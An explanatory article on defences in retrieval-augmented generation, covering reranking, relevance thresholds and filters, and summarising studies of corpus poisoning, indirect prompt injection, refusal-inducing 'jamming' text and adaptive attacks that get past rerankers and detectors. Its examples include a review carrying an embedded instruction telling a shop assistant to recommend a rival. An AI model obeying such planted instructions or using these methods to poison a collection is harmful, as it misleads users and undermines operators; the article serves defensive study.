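# Reranking and content filtering as defences in retrieval-augmented generation

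## What stands between the document collection and the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages in a document collection and gives them to a language model before it answers a question. On its own, the model answers from its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out private documents. With RAG, an operator can add a revised policy to the collection, and the next answer can draw on it without retraining. Search engines that write out answers work this way, as do many shopping assistants and office chatbots.

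RAG is inherently vulnerable because anyone who can write to the collection can put text in front of the model. This is often a large group. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced knowledge-corruption attacks on RAG, includes in it Wikipedia editors, people who run websites, and insiders with access to a company's own files. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) adds customers who leave feedback or reviews.

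Several stages determine which text from the collection reaches the model. Most are meant to improve answers and reduce cost, and they stop hostile text only as a side effect, if at all. Detectors of embedded instructions are the exception, since their only purpose is security.

### One question, step by step

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions using the shop's returns policy, product manuals and customer reviews. A customer asks how long she has to return opened headphones.

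Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into chunks, short pieces that the system stores and retrieves as units (also called passages here). OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference gives a default of 800 tokens (words or parts of words) per chunk, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. With these settings, a 10,000-token manual yields 24 chunks, and most sentences appear in two of them. The overlap keeps sentences together with their context, but it also means a filter that checks chunks one at a time usually has to catch a planted sentence twice.

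The retriever is the fast first stage. It compares the question with every chunk in the collection, either by shared keywords or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. Since the system computes the chunks' embeddings in advance, the comparison takes little compute even over millions of chunks. The retriever returns the *N* chunks with the highest scores, called the candidates.

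A reranker, which is slower and more exact than the retriever, then scores the candidates again, typically by processing question and chunk together. It gives each chunk *c* a relevance score *s*(*q*, *c*) for question *q* and passes on the *k* chunks with the highest scores. In Microsoft's Azure search service, *N* is 50 and scores run from 0 to 4, according to *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*. Microsoft explains elsewhere in its documentation that running this ranker over the whole collection would take too long and cost too much. A chunk that the retriever ranked 51st is therefore lost, however well it answers the question. A reranker can also score a shorter text than the one in the collection. In the Azure documentation of around 2024, the ranker worked from a summary of at most 256 tokens per document.

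A relevance filter may then drop every chunk it rates off-topic, whatever its rank. The simplest kind requires *s*(*q*, *c*) to reach a threshold *τ*. Unlike a reranker, which passes on *k* chunks even when all of them are poor, a filter can pass on none. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide warns that raising the threshold may exclude useful chunks along with weak ones. OpenAI's older documentation for its file-search tool gave defaults of up to 20 chunks and a threshold of 0, the bottom of the scale, so the filter removed nothing unless the operator raised the threshold.

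The model then receives the question and the remaining chunks in one prompt and writes the answer. In the headphones example, retrieval might select *N* = 50 candidates from a collection of 40,000 chunks, reranking might keep *k* = 5, and the filter might leave three.

Papers use these letters differently. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses *N* for the size of the whole collection and *n* for the number of candidates. Also, *q* often differs from what the user typed. OpenAI's tool rewrites questions and splits complicated ones into several searches, and Azure's "agentic retrieval" also sends several queries through the same ranker. One question can therefore produce several lists of candidates, and a planted chunk can appear in any of them.

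### Four kinds of unwanted text

Off-topic passages are the most common kind of unwanted text and are usually retrieved by accident. A retriever that matches similar wording will return a loudspeaker review along with the page on headphones. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeRAG*, a Chinese-language security benchmark, that an attacker can also deliberately flood a collection with related but unhelpful passages to crowd out the useful ones.

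False statements are harder to deal with because they have the same form as true ones. For example, a planted page with the wrong return deadline can look just like a genuine page. Corpus poisoning is the planting or altering of documents so that the system retrieves them and changes its answer. Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 90% with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions, on models of the GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 generation.

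Embedded instructions are addressed to the model rather than the reader. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea as indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, among other systems. They explained that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions". The user's request and the retrieved page reach the model as one run of text, and the model may follow a command in the page as if the user or developer had given it. Greshake and colleagues also showed that an injected instruction can affect which calls a model makes to other software, and that it can be used to extract a user's data.

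Attackers can also plant text meant to make the system refuse to answer. A business, for example, might want to stop an assistant from mentioning its bad reviews. Shafran and colleagues call this jamming and found that a single document could be enough to block the answer to a chosen question. Such an attack is hard to notice because models often decline to answer anyway, and a refusal contains no claim to check. Counting refusals can also miss attacks that cause what Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call "soft failures", fluent answers that convey no information.

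These kinds overlap. Refusal-inducing text is defined by its effect and may work without an instruction, in which case an instruction detector will miss it. Other authors use different categories. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of the field by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), separates misleading evidence from instruction-bearing text. This division matters most when choosing a defence, because false claims and commands are detected by different signs. *SafeRAG* uses the categories of noise, conflict, toxicity and denial of service. Its toxicity test consists of advertising worked into news passages, which fits the scheme here only loosely because the surrounding facts may all be true.

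### Relevance and harmlessness

A chunk's relevance to the question is separate from whether it is safe to pass to the model, and all four combinations can occur in the shop's collection.

| | Harmless | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | The shop's returns policy | A planted returns page with a false deadline or an embedded instruction |
| **Off-topic** | An honest review of a kettle | A kettle review with an embedded instruction |

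A relevance score separates chunks by how well they match the question. Filtering on it can remove the hostile kettle review, which is useful, but it removes the honest one too, because both are irrelevant. It gives no grounds for removing the planted returns page, and a page written to match the question closely may outscore the genuine policy. Attackers also have a strong incentive to write relevant text, since text that strays from the question tends not to reach the model. Yin and colleagues observed both effects in a product-search pipeline in 2026. The retriever dropped many documents whose hostile additions weakened their match with the query, and it promoted some whose additions strengthened it.

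Harmless off-topic documents deserve less worry than they usually get, at least with recent models. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions, each about one long document, and surrounded that document with others. gpt-5-mini answered 76.3% correctly with the source alone, 74.8% with four randomly chosen documents added, and 70.7% with four added documents that were on the same topic but lacked the answer. The difference between random and same-topic documents was statistically significant for gpt-5-mini when the researchers pooled the tests with two and four added documents. The difference was less consistent for other models, and gemini-3.5-flash did slightly worse with four random documents than with four same-topic ones.

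A relevance score is only an estimate, so a high score is weak evidence that a passage is safe to use, even when there is no attacker. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) call a passage relevant if it contains at least part of the correct answer and gives useful context for the question. They gave models one irrelevant passage at a time and told them to abstain if it didn't contain an answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway. In tests on open models from 2024 with 3 to 70 billion parameters, irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect in the top five positions. A passage that resembles an answer closely enough to mislead the ranker is likely to mislead the model as well.

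### What the tests measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system does what the attacker wanted. The definition of success varies between papers, so their percentages are seldom comparable. Zou and colleagues count a success when the system gives the false answer the attacker chose in advance, while Yin and colleagues count one when the promoted product appears among three recommendations. An ASR also means little without the figure for the same system undefended. In the tests of *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, the fixed attack succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to it would have appeared to work.

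The two basic measures of a detector are its true-positive rate, the share of hostile chunks it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless chunks it flags. A stricter threshold raises both. To compare detectors fairly, testers can fix one rate and report the other, for instance the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when most chunks are harmless. If the model is due to receive 20 harmless chunks and errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one chunk in a thousand is hostile and the detector catches 90% of those, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 chunks. Yin and colleagues measured the same effect on a detector they had trained themselves. Roughly 3% of its alarms were false when attacked and clean documents were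 equally common, but about 29% were false when the same detector was run on a mix with about nine clean documents for each attacked one.

Rerankers do not flag suspicious passages, so tests of them need measures that apply to any stage. One is the share of planted passages entering the stage that it removes. The other is the share of honest passages that it wrongly removes. A removal counts as wrong only if the honest passage would have helped to answer the question, because a reranker that cuts 50 candidates to 5 is meant to discard the other 45, most of them honest. If 5 planted passages and 4 helpful honest ones enter a stage, and 1 planted and 3 helpful honest ones come out, the stage has removed 80% of the planted passages and wrongly removed 25% of the honest ones.

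Liang and colleagues average the share of honest evidence kept and the share of attack text kept out. For the example just given, the average is 77.5%. A single number is convenient for comparing systems, but a builder needs both shares, because a stage that lets everything through and a stage that blocks everything both score 50%.

Tests also report answer accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly, ideally both with and without an attack, because removal alone does not determine the answer. The one planted chunk that got through may be enough to change it, and the lost honest chunk may have repeated what the other three already contained. Amiraz and colleagues accept any answer that contains the reference answer as a string. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it would also pass a reply that mentions the right answer and rejects it. Luo and colleagues had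 another language model grade the replies, which handles varied wording better but adds the grader's own errors.

### Static and adaptive attacks

All these figures depend on the attack used in the test. A static attack is fixed in advance, without reference to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed with that defence in view, often by trying a text, observing the result and revising. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they give a fair idea of protection against people who copy known attacks, but anyone who can query the system and keep editing a document in its collection can adapt their attack.

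Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on a range of defences, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. The average attack success rate (ASR) on the small open model Qwen3-4B was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones; on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences with the best static results had an adaptive ASR of up to 50%. These tests used agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, so the exact figures do not transfer to a question-answering system over a document collection. However, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern more widely in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time,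 although the original papers had reported ASRs near zero for the majority.

An adaptive test that fails to break a defence is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injected instructions, includes a test with an automated adaptive attacker. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* explicitly limits its claims of robustness to static attacks, because these failures give no information about what a better adaptive attacker would find.

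## Ranking passages by relevance and dropping the weak ones

Rerankers and relevance filters can remove hostile text only when it is off-topic. How reliably they remove it depends on how the reranker computes its scores, how many chunks it passes on and where the operator sets any threshold.

### Scoring question and chunk separately or together

An embedding retriever scores a chunk by how similar its embedding *E*(*c*) is to the question's embedding *E*(*q*), for instance by their dot product. The system computes *E*(*c*) before it has the question, so it has to use the same list of numbers for every question about the chunk. Suppose one page of the shop's policy allows 30 days to return unopened headphones and another allows 14 days for opened ones. Both pages are about returning headphones, so their embeddings will probably be close, though only one page answers the customer's question.

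A cross-encoder, the classic kind of reranker, joins the question and the chunk into one text and runs a neural network on it. Every word of the question can then affect how the network processes every word of the chunk, so it may detect that "opened" and "unopened" do not match. Developers train it on questions paired with passages that are labelled for relevance but not for safety.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a reranker must run its full network on every pair of question and passage, and can do none of this work before the question arrives. In *Preference Is Not Position* (2026), a reranker from the open BGE family scored 55,502 pairs in 366 seconds on one consumer graphics card, or about 150 a second. At that rate, scoring the 50 candidates for one question would take a third of a second, and scoring all 40,000 chunks in the shop's collection would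 take more than four minutes. Speeds vary a lot with the set-up. *RAGtifier* (2025) reported about 8.6 seconds for 300 documents with a BGE reranker, or about 35 a second.

A reranker that processes the question and passage together can still rank a passage that denies the correct answer above one that states it. The main test in *Preference Is Not Position* used pairs of passages that differ by a negation, with one question for each passage. When reranking 20 candidates, the BGE model put the right passage above the other one in the pair for 70% of questions, but it got both questions right for only 43% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. A Qwen reranker scored 77% and 59%.

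### Four ways to rank with a language model

Many newer rerankers are language models prompted or trained to rank. They differ in how many chunks they process at once.

In pointwise ranking, the model is given the question and one chunk and prompted to reply "yes" or "no" on whether the chunk is relevant. The score comes from the probabilities of the two replies, for example *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no)). Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker models work this way. The method needs access to these probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose.

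In pairwise ranking, the model compares two chunks and judges which is more relevant. A chunk can earn one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie. Comparing all pairs among *n* chunks takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls, though a sorting algorithm can rank them with far fewer.

Listwise ranking puts many chunks in one prompt and asks the model to rank them all. If the list is too long, the system works through it in overlapping windows, usually from the bottom up, so a good chunk can move up from one window to the next. Setwise ranking also shows the model several chunks but asks only for the best one, and a sorting algorithm combines these choices into a ranking.

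| Method | What the prompt asks | Calls for 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Is this chunk relevant? | 50 |
| Pairwise | Which of these two is more relevant? | 1,225 for all pairs |
| Listwise | What is the right order? | 4, with windows of 20 chunks that move by 10 |
| Setwise | Which of these is the most relevant? | 17 to find the single best chunk, in groups of four |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to how much computation a method needs, because calls differ in length. With the listwise settings in the table, the model processes each chunk 1.6 times on average, as *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) also found. Newer designs don't fit neatly into these categories. According to *Re³Rank* (2026), jina-reranker-v3.5 scores all 50 candidates in a single pass, while GroupRank scores them in groups of ten and averages two passes with the order shuffled.

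The chunks are shuffled because listwise results depend on their order. In a pointwise ranker, a hostile chunk can distort only its own score, but the other three methods put it in the same prompt as the chunks it is compared with, so it could also affect how they are ranked.

### Accuracy and cost

The usual measure of ranking quality is nDCG@10. It scores the first ten results, giving relevant passages more weight the higher they rank. A score of 100 means the order is the best possible.

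Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, compared 22 reranking methods. On a web-search test from 2019, listwise ranking with GPT-4 scored 75.6, a pointwise ranker built on LLaMA-2-7B scored 74.3, and the best pairwise and setwise results were 72.7 and 71.1. GPT-4 was by far the largest of these models, so its lead is weak evidence that listwise ranking is better. *RankSteer* (2026) gives a fairer comparison because it ran the methods on the same underlying models. In its tests, pointwise ranking with corrected scores did slightly worse than listwise ranking and showed no statistically significant difference from setwise ranking.

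Abdallah and colleagues also wrote 148 questions about events after April 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. The models scored 5 to 15% lower on these questions than on the older benchmarks. Some of the drop may reflect harder questions, but it is a good reason to doubt that published scores predict performance on a private collection.

In *HAKARI-Bench*, Tateno (2026) tested 11 rerankers on 551 retrieval tasks in 43 languages, each with a fixed list of 100 candidates. Only one reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, ordered the same candidates better than the best embedding model, scoring 68.0 against 65.5. The multilingual cross-encoder bge-reranker-v2-m3 scored 63.1. Cross-encoders did better on the short questions and passages that resemble their training data. An English-only one scored 70.2 on short English texts, against 68.6 for the best embedding model. Adding a reranker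 can therefore make the ranking worse, particularly with long documents, code or unusual questions.

Small models trained for ranking are usually a better choice than general language models prompted to rank. On the new questions, Abdallah and colleagues' fastest accurate model, a small cross-encoder, finished in 27 seconds. A general Llama model with one billion parameters, prompted to rank lists, took over 53 minutes and was less accurate. MongoDB (2025), which sells a reranker, reported that its model was up to 60 times cheaper, 48 times faster and 15% more accurate than leading general models. These are a vendor's best-case figures, so they probably overstate the typical advantage, but they also favour the dedicated model. Among dedicated rerankers, the measurements in *RenderRank* (2026) imply that a model with 150 million parameters processes text nearly five times as fast as Qwen3-Reranker-4B.

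### How many candidates to rerank

A reranker cannot recover relevant documents that are missing from its candidate list. In Tateno's tests, about 14% of the relevant documents were missing even with 100 candidates.

How many passages to rerank depends mostly on the retriever. *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (2026) measured how many candidates must be reranked to match the results of reranking 1,000, using a collection of 8.8 million web passages. With SPLADE, a retriever that learns how to weight keywords, an average of about 20 was enough. With BM25, which matches keywords by a fixed formula, it took about a third of the 1,000. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), doubling the list from 50 to 100 roughly doubled the reranking work, added only eight passages known to be relevant, and produced no clear gain. The system in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026),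 which matches claims on social media to scientific papers, did about equally well at every depth from 20 to 100, with 50 slightly ahead.

Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) showed in *Drowning in Documents* that the gains from reranking shrink as the list of candidate documents grows, and that beyond some length the results get worse. Rerankers often gave high scores to documents that had nothing to do with the question, and each extra candidate is another opportunity for this error.

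Whether a reranker benefits from more candidates may depend on its training. *Glance* (2026) tested a reranker that processes all candidates in one pass. Without training, it did best with 20 candidates and worse with 100. After 39 minutes of training, its performance kept improving as candidates were added, up to 100. The test covered only 100 questions, with passages cut to 100 words.

Fifty chunks to rerank is a sensible starting point for a decent retriever. An operator whose retriever uses only keywords should try more. Operators can check their choice by counting how often the useful chunk comes from the lower half of the retrieved list.

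### How many chunks to keep

A small *k* risks leaving out part of the answer, while a large one lets in more distracting and hostile text. In most tests, a handful of passages works best. *DeepEra* (2026), a reranking system for scientific questions, was tested with 3, 5, 10 and 15 passages and did best with five. Beyond ten, it found slightly more of the relevant material but lost precision. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), three passages were best for questions about materials science and five for questions about vaccine adjuvants. The exact number often makes little difference. In 21 comparisons on small models in *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), five passages did best in 11 and three did best in 10.

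The right number of passages, *k*, depends on the question. The headphones question needs one sentence, while a comparison of four warranties needs at least four passages. In *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems*, Xia, Yamangil and Wang (2026) group a large set of sample questions by similarity and work out a suitable *k* for each group. A new question gets the *k* of the group it falls into, which adds almost no delay.

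### Thresholds and relevance checks

A more basic flaw of a fixed *k* is that the model receives *k* chunks even when none is relevant. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop repairs vintage radios, and no document mentions it. The three best chunks might score 0.21, 0.15 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With *k* = 3, the model still receives all three, because the rule uses only their order. A threshold of 0.5 would remove them all, and the assistant could reply that it found nothing.

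A threshold works only if scores mean the same thing from one question to the next. Ranking does not require this, since adding 5 to every score leaves the order unchanged but makes a threshold of 0.5 useless. Scales also differ between products. *Re³Rank* took a probability from Qwen3-Reranker and a raw, unbounded number from zerank-2, so a threshold for one is meaningless for the other. Even within one pointwise model, Abdallah and colleagues note that scores can shift with the wording of the prompt. Pairwise points are even less suitable for a threshold, because the best of 50 useless chunks can win all 49 of its comparisons. A listwise ranker that returns only an order provides no score to compare with a threshold.

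The operator therefore has to calibrate the threshold on the system's own questions and documents. One way is to collect a few hundred real questions, including some that the collection cannot answer, run them through the reranker, and have people mark which chunks are useful. If they mark 200 useful chunks and the operator accepts losing 5% of them, the operator sets the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, which drops ten. The operator can then check how much of the unmarked, off-topic text falls below that threshold. If very little does, the reranker does not separate useful chunks from off-topic ones well enough for a threshold to help. The operator has to repeat the calibration after changing the reranker, prompt or chunk size.

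A language model can also judge whether each chunk is relevant, answering yes or no. This is easy to set up, but it still involves a threshold, set implicitly by the prompt's wording and the model's tendencies. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, tested such a check on 23,088 questions about financial documents. GPT-4.1-mini rated the top five documents as relevant, ambiguous or irrelevant, and if it rated none relevant, the system reworded the question and searched again. This happened for 63% of questions. The right document was among the original five for about 69% of questions, so for at least 32% of all questions the model was shown the right document but did not rate it relevant. With the check, the final top five included the right document for 65.8% of questions, compared with 69.5% for the same search without it.

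Other checks have worked better. The evidence filter in *DeepEra* improved results at every *k* tested. Before switching on a check, an operator should measure how many useful chunks it discards, as with a threshold.

### Six chunks and three places

In this example, the retriever has found six candidates for the headphones question, and the reranker keeps three. All the scores are invented.

| Chunk | Retriever's rank | Reranker's score | Reaches the model |
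|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page: return periods for opened electronics | 3 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Review about returning opened headphones, with an added instruction to the assistant to recommend a rival shop | 1 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Policy page: condition in which opened goods must come back | 5 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Headphone manual: pairing with a phone | 2 | 0.34 | No |
| Review of a loudspeaker | 4 | 0.12 | No |
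| Review of a kettle, with the same added instruction | 6 | 0.02 | No |

The reranker has worked well. It has moved down a manual page that only mentions headphones and moved up a policy page that the retriever had ranked fifth. The kettle review was also dropped, along with the instruction it contained. But the same instruction still reaches the model in the headphones review, because most of that review is about the customer's question.

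A threshold of 0.5 changes nothing here, while 0.9 would remove the hostile review but also the policy page on the condition of returned goods. A yes/no relevance check would probably let the review through, since it is relevant.

### What off-topic text does to answers

Removing irrelevant text helps even without an attacker, though how much depends on the kind of text. Amiraz and colleagues gave models a passage containing the answer and added one irrelevant passage, or distractor. They called a distractor hard if a model given only that passage would answer with a probability above 0.8, and weak if the probability was below 0.2. Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with the good passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added, and 75.2% with a hard one. Across seven open models from 2024, adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points.

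Among model-written distractors, those that only shared the question's topic were the least harmful on average. The most harmful gave a wrong answer along with a warning that it might not be true. A relevance filter is best at removing the least harmful kind. Another remedy, training the answering model on hard distractors, raised accuracy by up to about 7.5 points over training on ordinary retrieved passages.

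Reranking clearly gives the model more relevant documents in many settings. In the financial test, Cohere's Rerank v4.0 Pro raised the share of questions with the right document in the top five from 69.5% to 81.6%. Akarsu and colleagues did not measure answers with the reranker in place, but their other results suggest the benefit would be limited. GPT-5.4 answered 34.6% of questions correctly from the unreranked documents and 40.3% when given the right document, so perfect retrieval would have added about six percentage points.

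Reranking has less to remove when the retriever is already good. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026), reranking halved the share of irrelevant passages in the top three, but only from 1.48% to 0.73%. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) found only marginal gains from reranking on questions whose answers a reader has to infer, since a passage can support such an answer without resembling it.

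*SafeRAG*, the Chinese-language benchmark from January 2025, tests noise that filters let through. Liang and colleagues argue that simple filters can deal with ordinary noise, meaning passages on a similar topic that lack the answer. They therefore tested "silver noise", passages that each contain part of the answer. A few of these are harmless, but when many repeat the same part, they displace passages that contain the rest.

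The benchmark has 100 questions based on news from August and September 2024, each with eight passages of genuine evidence. Liang and colleagues tested 14 components: four retrieval set-ups, two filters and eight answering models. In the standard noise test, the model received six passages, three of them silver noise. Answers became less complete as the share of noise rose, regardless of the stage at which it was added. About half the noise placed in the collection was never retrieved. The set-up that combined keyword and embedding search with a reranker resisted noise best.

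One filter was a language model told to drop passages that gave no support for an answer and keep any that gave partial support. Silver noise gives partial support by definition, so it meets the standard for keeping. Its flaw is repetition, which checking each passage against the question cannot detect. The other filter summarised the retrieved text and lost details that the answer needed.

The first filter did hardly better than no filter against disguised advertising and text meant to cause a refusal, while the summariser removed much of both. With GPT-4 as the answering model, the refusal attack failed only 16% of the time, and with GPT-4o 28%, but it failed every time with two small models, Baichuan 13B and ChatGLM 6B. Liang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to such text. Size alone is a poor explanation, since ChatGLM 6B was also the worst of the eight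 models at resisting advertising and false facts.

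## Testing a reranker against planted documents

In published tests, reranking has weakened older poisoning attacks but made some embedded instructions more effective. The results differ partly because a conventional cross-encoder only scores text, while a general language model prompted to rank can also follow commands in the text it is ranking.

### Planted false answers

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests three published poisoning attacks against two versions of a RAG system. The simple version, which most attack papers use, has no chunking and no reranker, so whatever the retriever ranks highest goes straight to the model. The fuller version splits documents into chunks of 128 to 512 characters and reorders the retrieved chunks with a conventional reranker, either MonoT5 or BGE-Reranker-Base. Six models generated the answers, including LLaMA-2-7B,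 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

One of the three attacks was PoisonedRAG, from Zou and colleagues. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 88.2% in the simple system to 13.3% in the fuller one. The success rates of the other two attacks fell from 90.2% to 15.1% and from 94.3% to 32.2%. Across three question collections and all six models, the attacks succeeded 84 to 96% of the time in the simple system and 12 to 37% in the fuller one.

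Most of the lost accuracy came back too. In the simple system, PoisonedRAG reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.2% to 32.6%. In the fuller system, accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 40.3%, and Qwen3-Max lost almost nothing. (In the simple system, the attack's success rate and the accuracy under attack add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies contained both the false answer and the correct one.)

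Nie and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. One is that chunking splits the planted text. Suppose someone plants a page in the shop's collection that discusses opened headphones at length and ends with a false return deadline. The whole page matches the customer's question well. Once the system cuts it into short chunks, the chunk that matches the question may lack the deadline, and the chunk with the deadline may not mention headphones.

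Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question remained in its best chunk, dividing the chunk's similarity by the whole document's. The rerankers reliably kept a chunk only if this ratio was at least about 0.7. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the three attacks, and no planted document reached 0.7. With 512-character chunks, the median was about 0.39 higher, close to the threshold.

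The other reason is that rerankers favour passages that answer the question by themselves. Text written to rank highly in an embedding retriever can resemble the question in subject and wording without answering it, and a cross-encoder can give such text a low score.

Splitting probably has less effect in many real systems, because their chunks are larger. A chunk of 128 characters holds about 20 words. OpenAI's default of 800 tokens holds roughly 3,000 characters of English, so a short planted text would usually fit whole in one chunk.

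Nie and colleagues also changed chunking and reranking together, so their comparison doesn't show how much the reranker contributed. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), reranking alone reduced how often a planted passage appeared in the top ten, from 84.6% of cases to 73.2%. That paper used a different attack and measure, but its result is a reason not to credit the reranker with the whole drop from 88% to 13%. A builder can measure the reranker's contribution by keeping the chunking fixed and testing the same planted documents with the reranker on and off. The model should receive the same number of chunks both times, because a shorter list removes planted text with or without a reranker.

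All these figures are for static attacks, which were written without a reranker in mind. When Nie and colleagues designed the planted text to account for chunking and reranking, it again succeeded about 90% of the time. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, an ICML 2026 paper, also found that reranking greatly weakens earlier attacks, but that an attack designed to pass the reranker can still succeed with a single planted document.

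This is expected, since a false passage can be as clear and self-contained as a true one. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking beyond the reranker's score for signs of poisoning in the cross-encoder's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce the score.

### Following an embedded instruction through the pipeline

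In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) added one unrelated sentence to relevant, top-ranked passages and measured how far their rank fell. Four conventional rerankers still placed the altered passage in the top five 42 to 97% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better at demoting it.

In May 2026, Yin and colleagues tested real injected instructions on a shopping assistant that recommends three products. Earlier tests of such attacks put the attacker's edited product description directly into the model's prompt, which assumes it would have been retrieved and ranked highly enough to get there. But the edit can change the description's rank.

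The products and queries came from a public Amazon search collection in which people have labelled how well each product fits each query. Yin and colleagues drew 200 queries for a keyword retriever and 200 for an embedding retriever. The retriever passed ten products to the reranker, the open model Qwen3-8B, which was prompted to rank the whole list. Qwen3-8B was then given the top five and prompted to recommend three.

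For each query, Yin and colleagues separately attacked the products that the reranker had placed sixth and tenth before any attack. Only the top five reached the recommending model, so any attacked product that got there did so because of the edit. Across all queries, the two positions and two retrievers gave 800 attacked products for each attack.

The test covered seven attacks of three kinds. One adds the same instruction to every product. Three use a language model to write persuasive text and improve it over several rounds. The last three are gradient-based, meaning they use the target model's internal workings to search for effective strings of words and symbols.

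After each edit, the researchers rebuilt the search index and checked whether the product still made the retriever's top ten, whether it made the reranker's top five and so reached the recommending model, and whether that model recommended it.

Retrieval removed about 20% of the attacked products that started in tenth place and 11.5% of those that started in sixth. Among the products in tenth place, it removed 41% of those carrying the fixed instruction, because the added text weakened the match between product and query. It removed only about 8% of those carrying attacks written by a language model, because that text stayed close to what the customer was looking for. The choice of retriever mostly made no difference.

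To isolate the reranker's effect, Yin and colleagues separately tested a fixed set of ten candidates, with the attacked product always in tenth place. They compared giving all ten directly to the recommending model with reranking them first. Reranking raised the attack success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The increase was 25.5 points for the four attacks written in ordinary language and 4.5 points for the three gradient-based ones. Passing only the top five to the model after reranking lowered the rate by an average of 4.6 points.

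Cutting the list to five lowered the fixed instruction's success rate by only half a point, because the reranker had nearly always moved the products containing it well up the list. The same cut lowered the success rate of one of the model-written attacks by 17 points, making it less successful than it had been with no reranker. A shorter list therefore helps against text that the reranker moves only part of the way up.

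The attacks may not have caused all of the 16.5-point gain. A product in last place can only stay there or rise, and some products would have risen on their merits. Yin and colleagues give no figure for unaltered products in this test. The gradient-based attacks barely worked and still gained 4.5 points, so the gain without any attack may be about that size.

The starting position also favoured a large increase. In another test, Yin and colleagues moved the same attacked products between sixth and tenth place. The reranker was more likely to promote products that came later in its input, while the recommending model tended to recommend products that came earlier. Tenth place therefore helped an attack on the reranker but hindered one on the recommending model. An attacked product that started in the middle of the list would probably have gained less from reranking.

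The next table gives results for the whole pipeline, averaged over both retrievers and all attacks of each kind. The first three columns of figures are for products that started in tenth place.

| Kind of attack | Survived retrieval | Reached the model | Recommended | Recommended after starting sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 29.0% |
| Written by a language model | 91.8% | 57.3% | 46.8% | 64.0% |
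| Gradient-based | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

The gradient-based attacks failed mainly at the reranker. The researchers had tuned them on the same model that did the reranking, but to influence its recommendations, and this did not carry over to its rankings. Retrieval eliminated many products that carried the fixed instruction, and the reranker eliminated many more. With retrieval held fixed, the instruction had succeeded 43.5% of the time, about three times as often as in this test.

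Model-written attacks are the main concern. The best one succeeded 53.5% of the time from tenth place. This was slightly more often than when the researchers held retrieval fixed, because its text improved the match with the query. It also promoted products that people had labelled irrelevant about as well as relevant ones, and it evaded every off-the-shelf detector that Yin and colleagues tried.

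Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overstated the threat. That holds for two of the three kinds of attack, but less well for products that start just below the cut. For products in sixth place, the average success rate over all seven attacks was 33% whether or not retrieval could drop the product, because gains for the model-written attacks offset losses for the fixed instruction. An attacker who can choose which document to alter would presumably choose one that already ranks fairly well.

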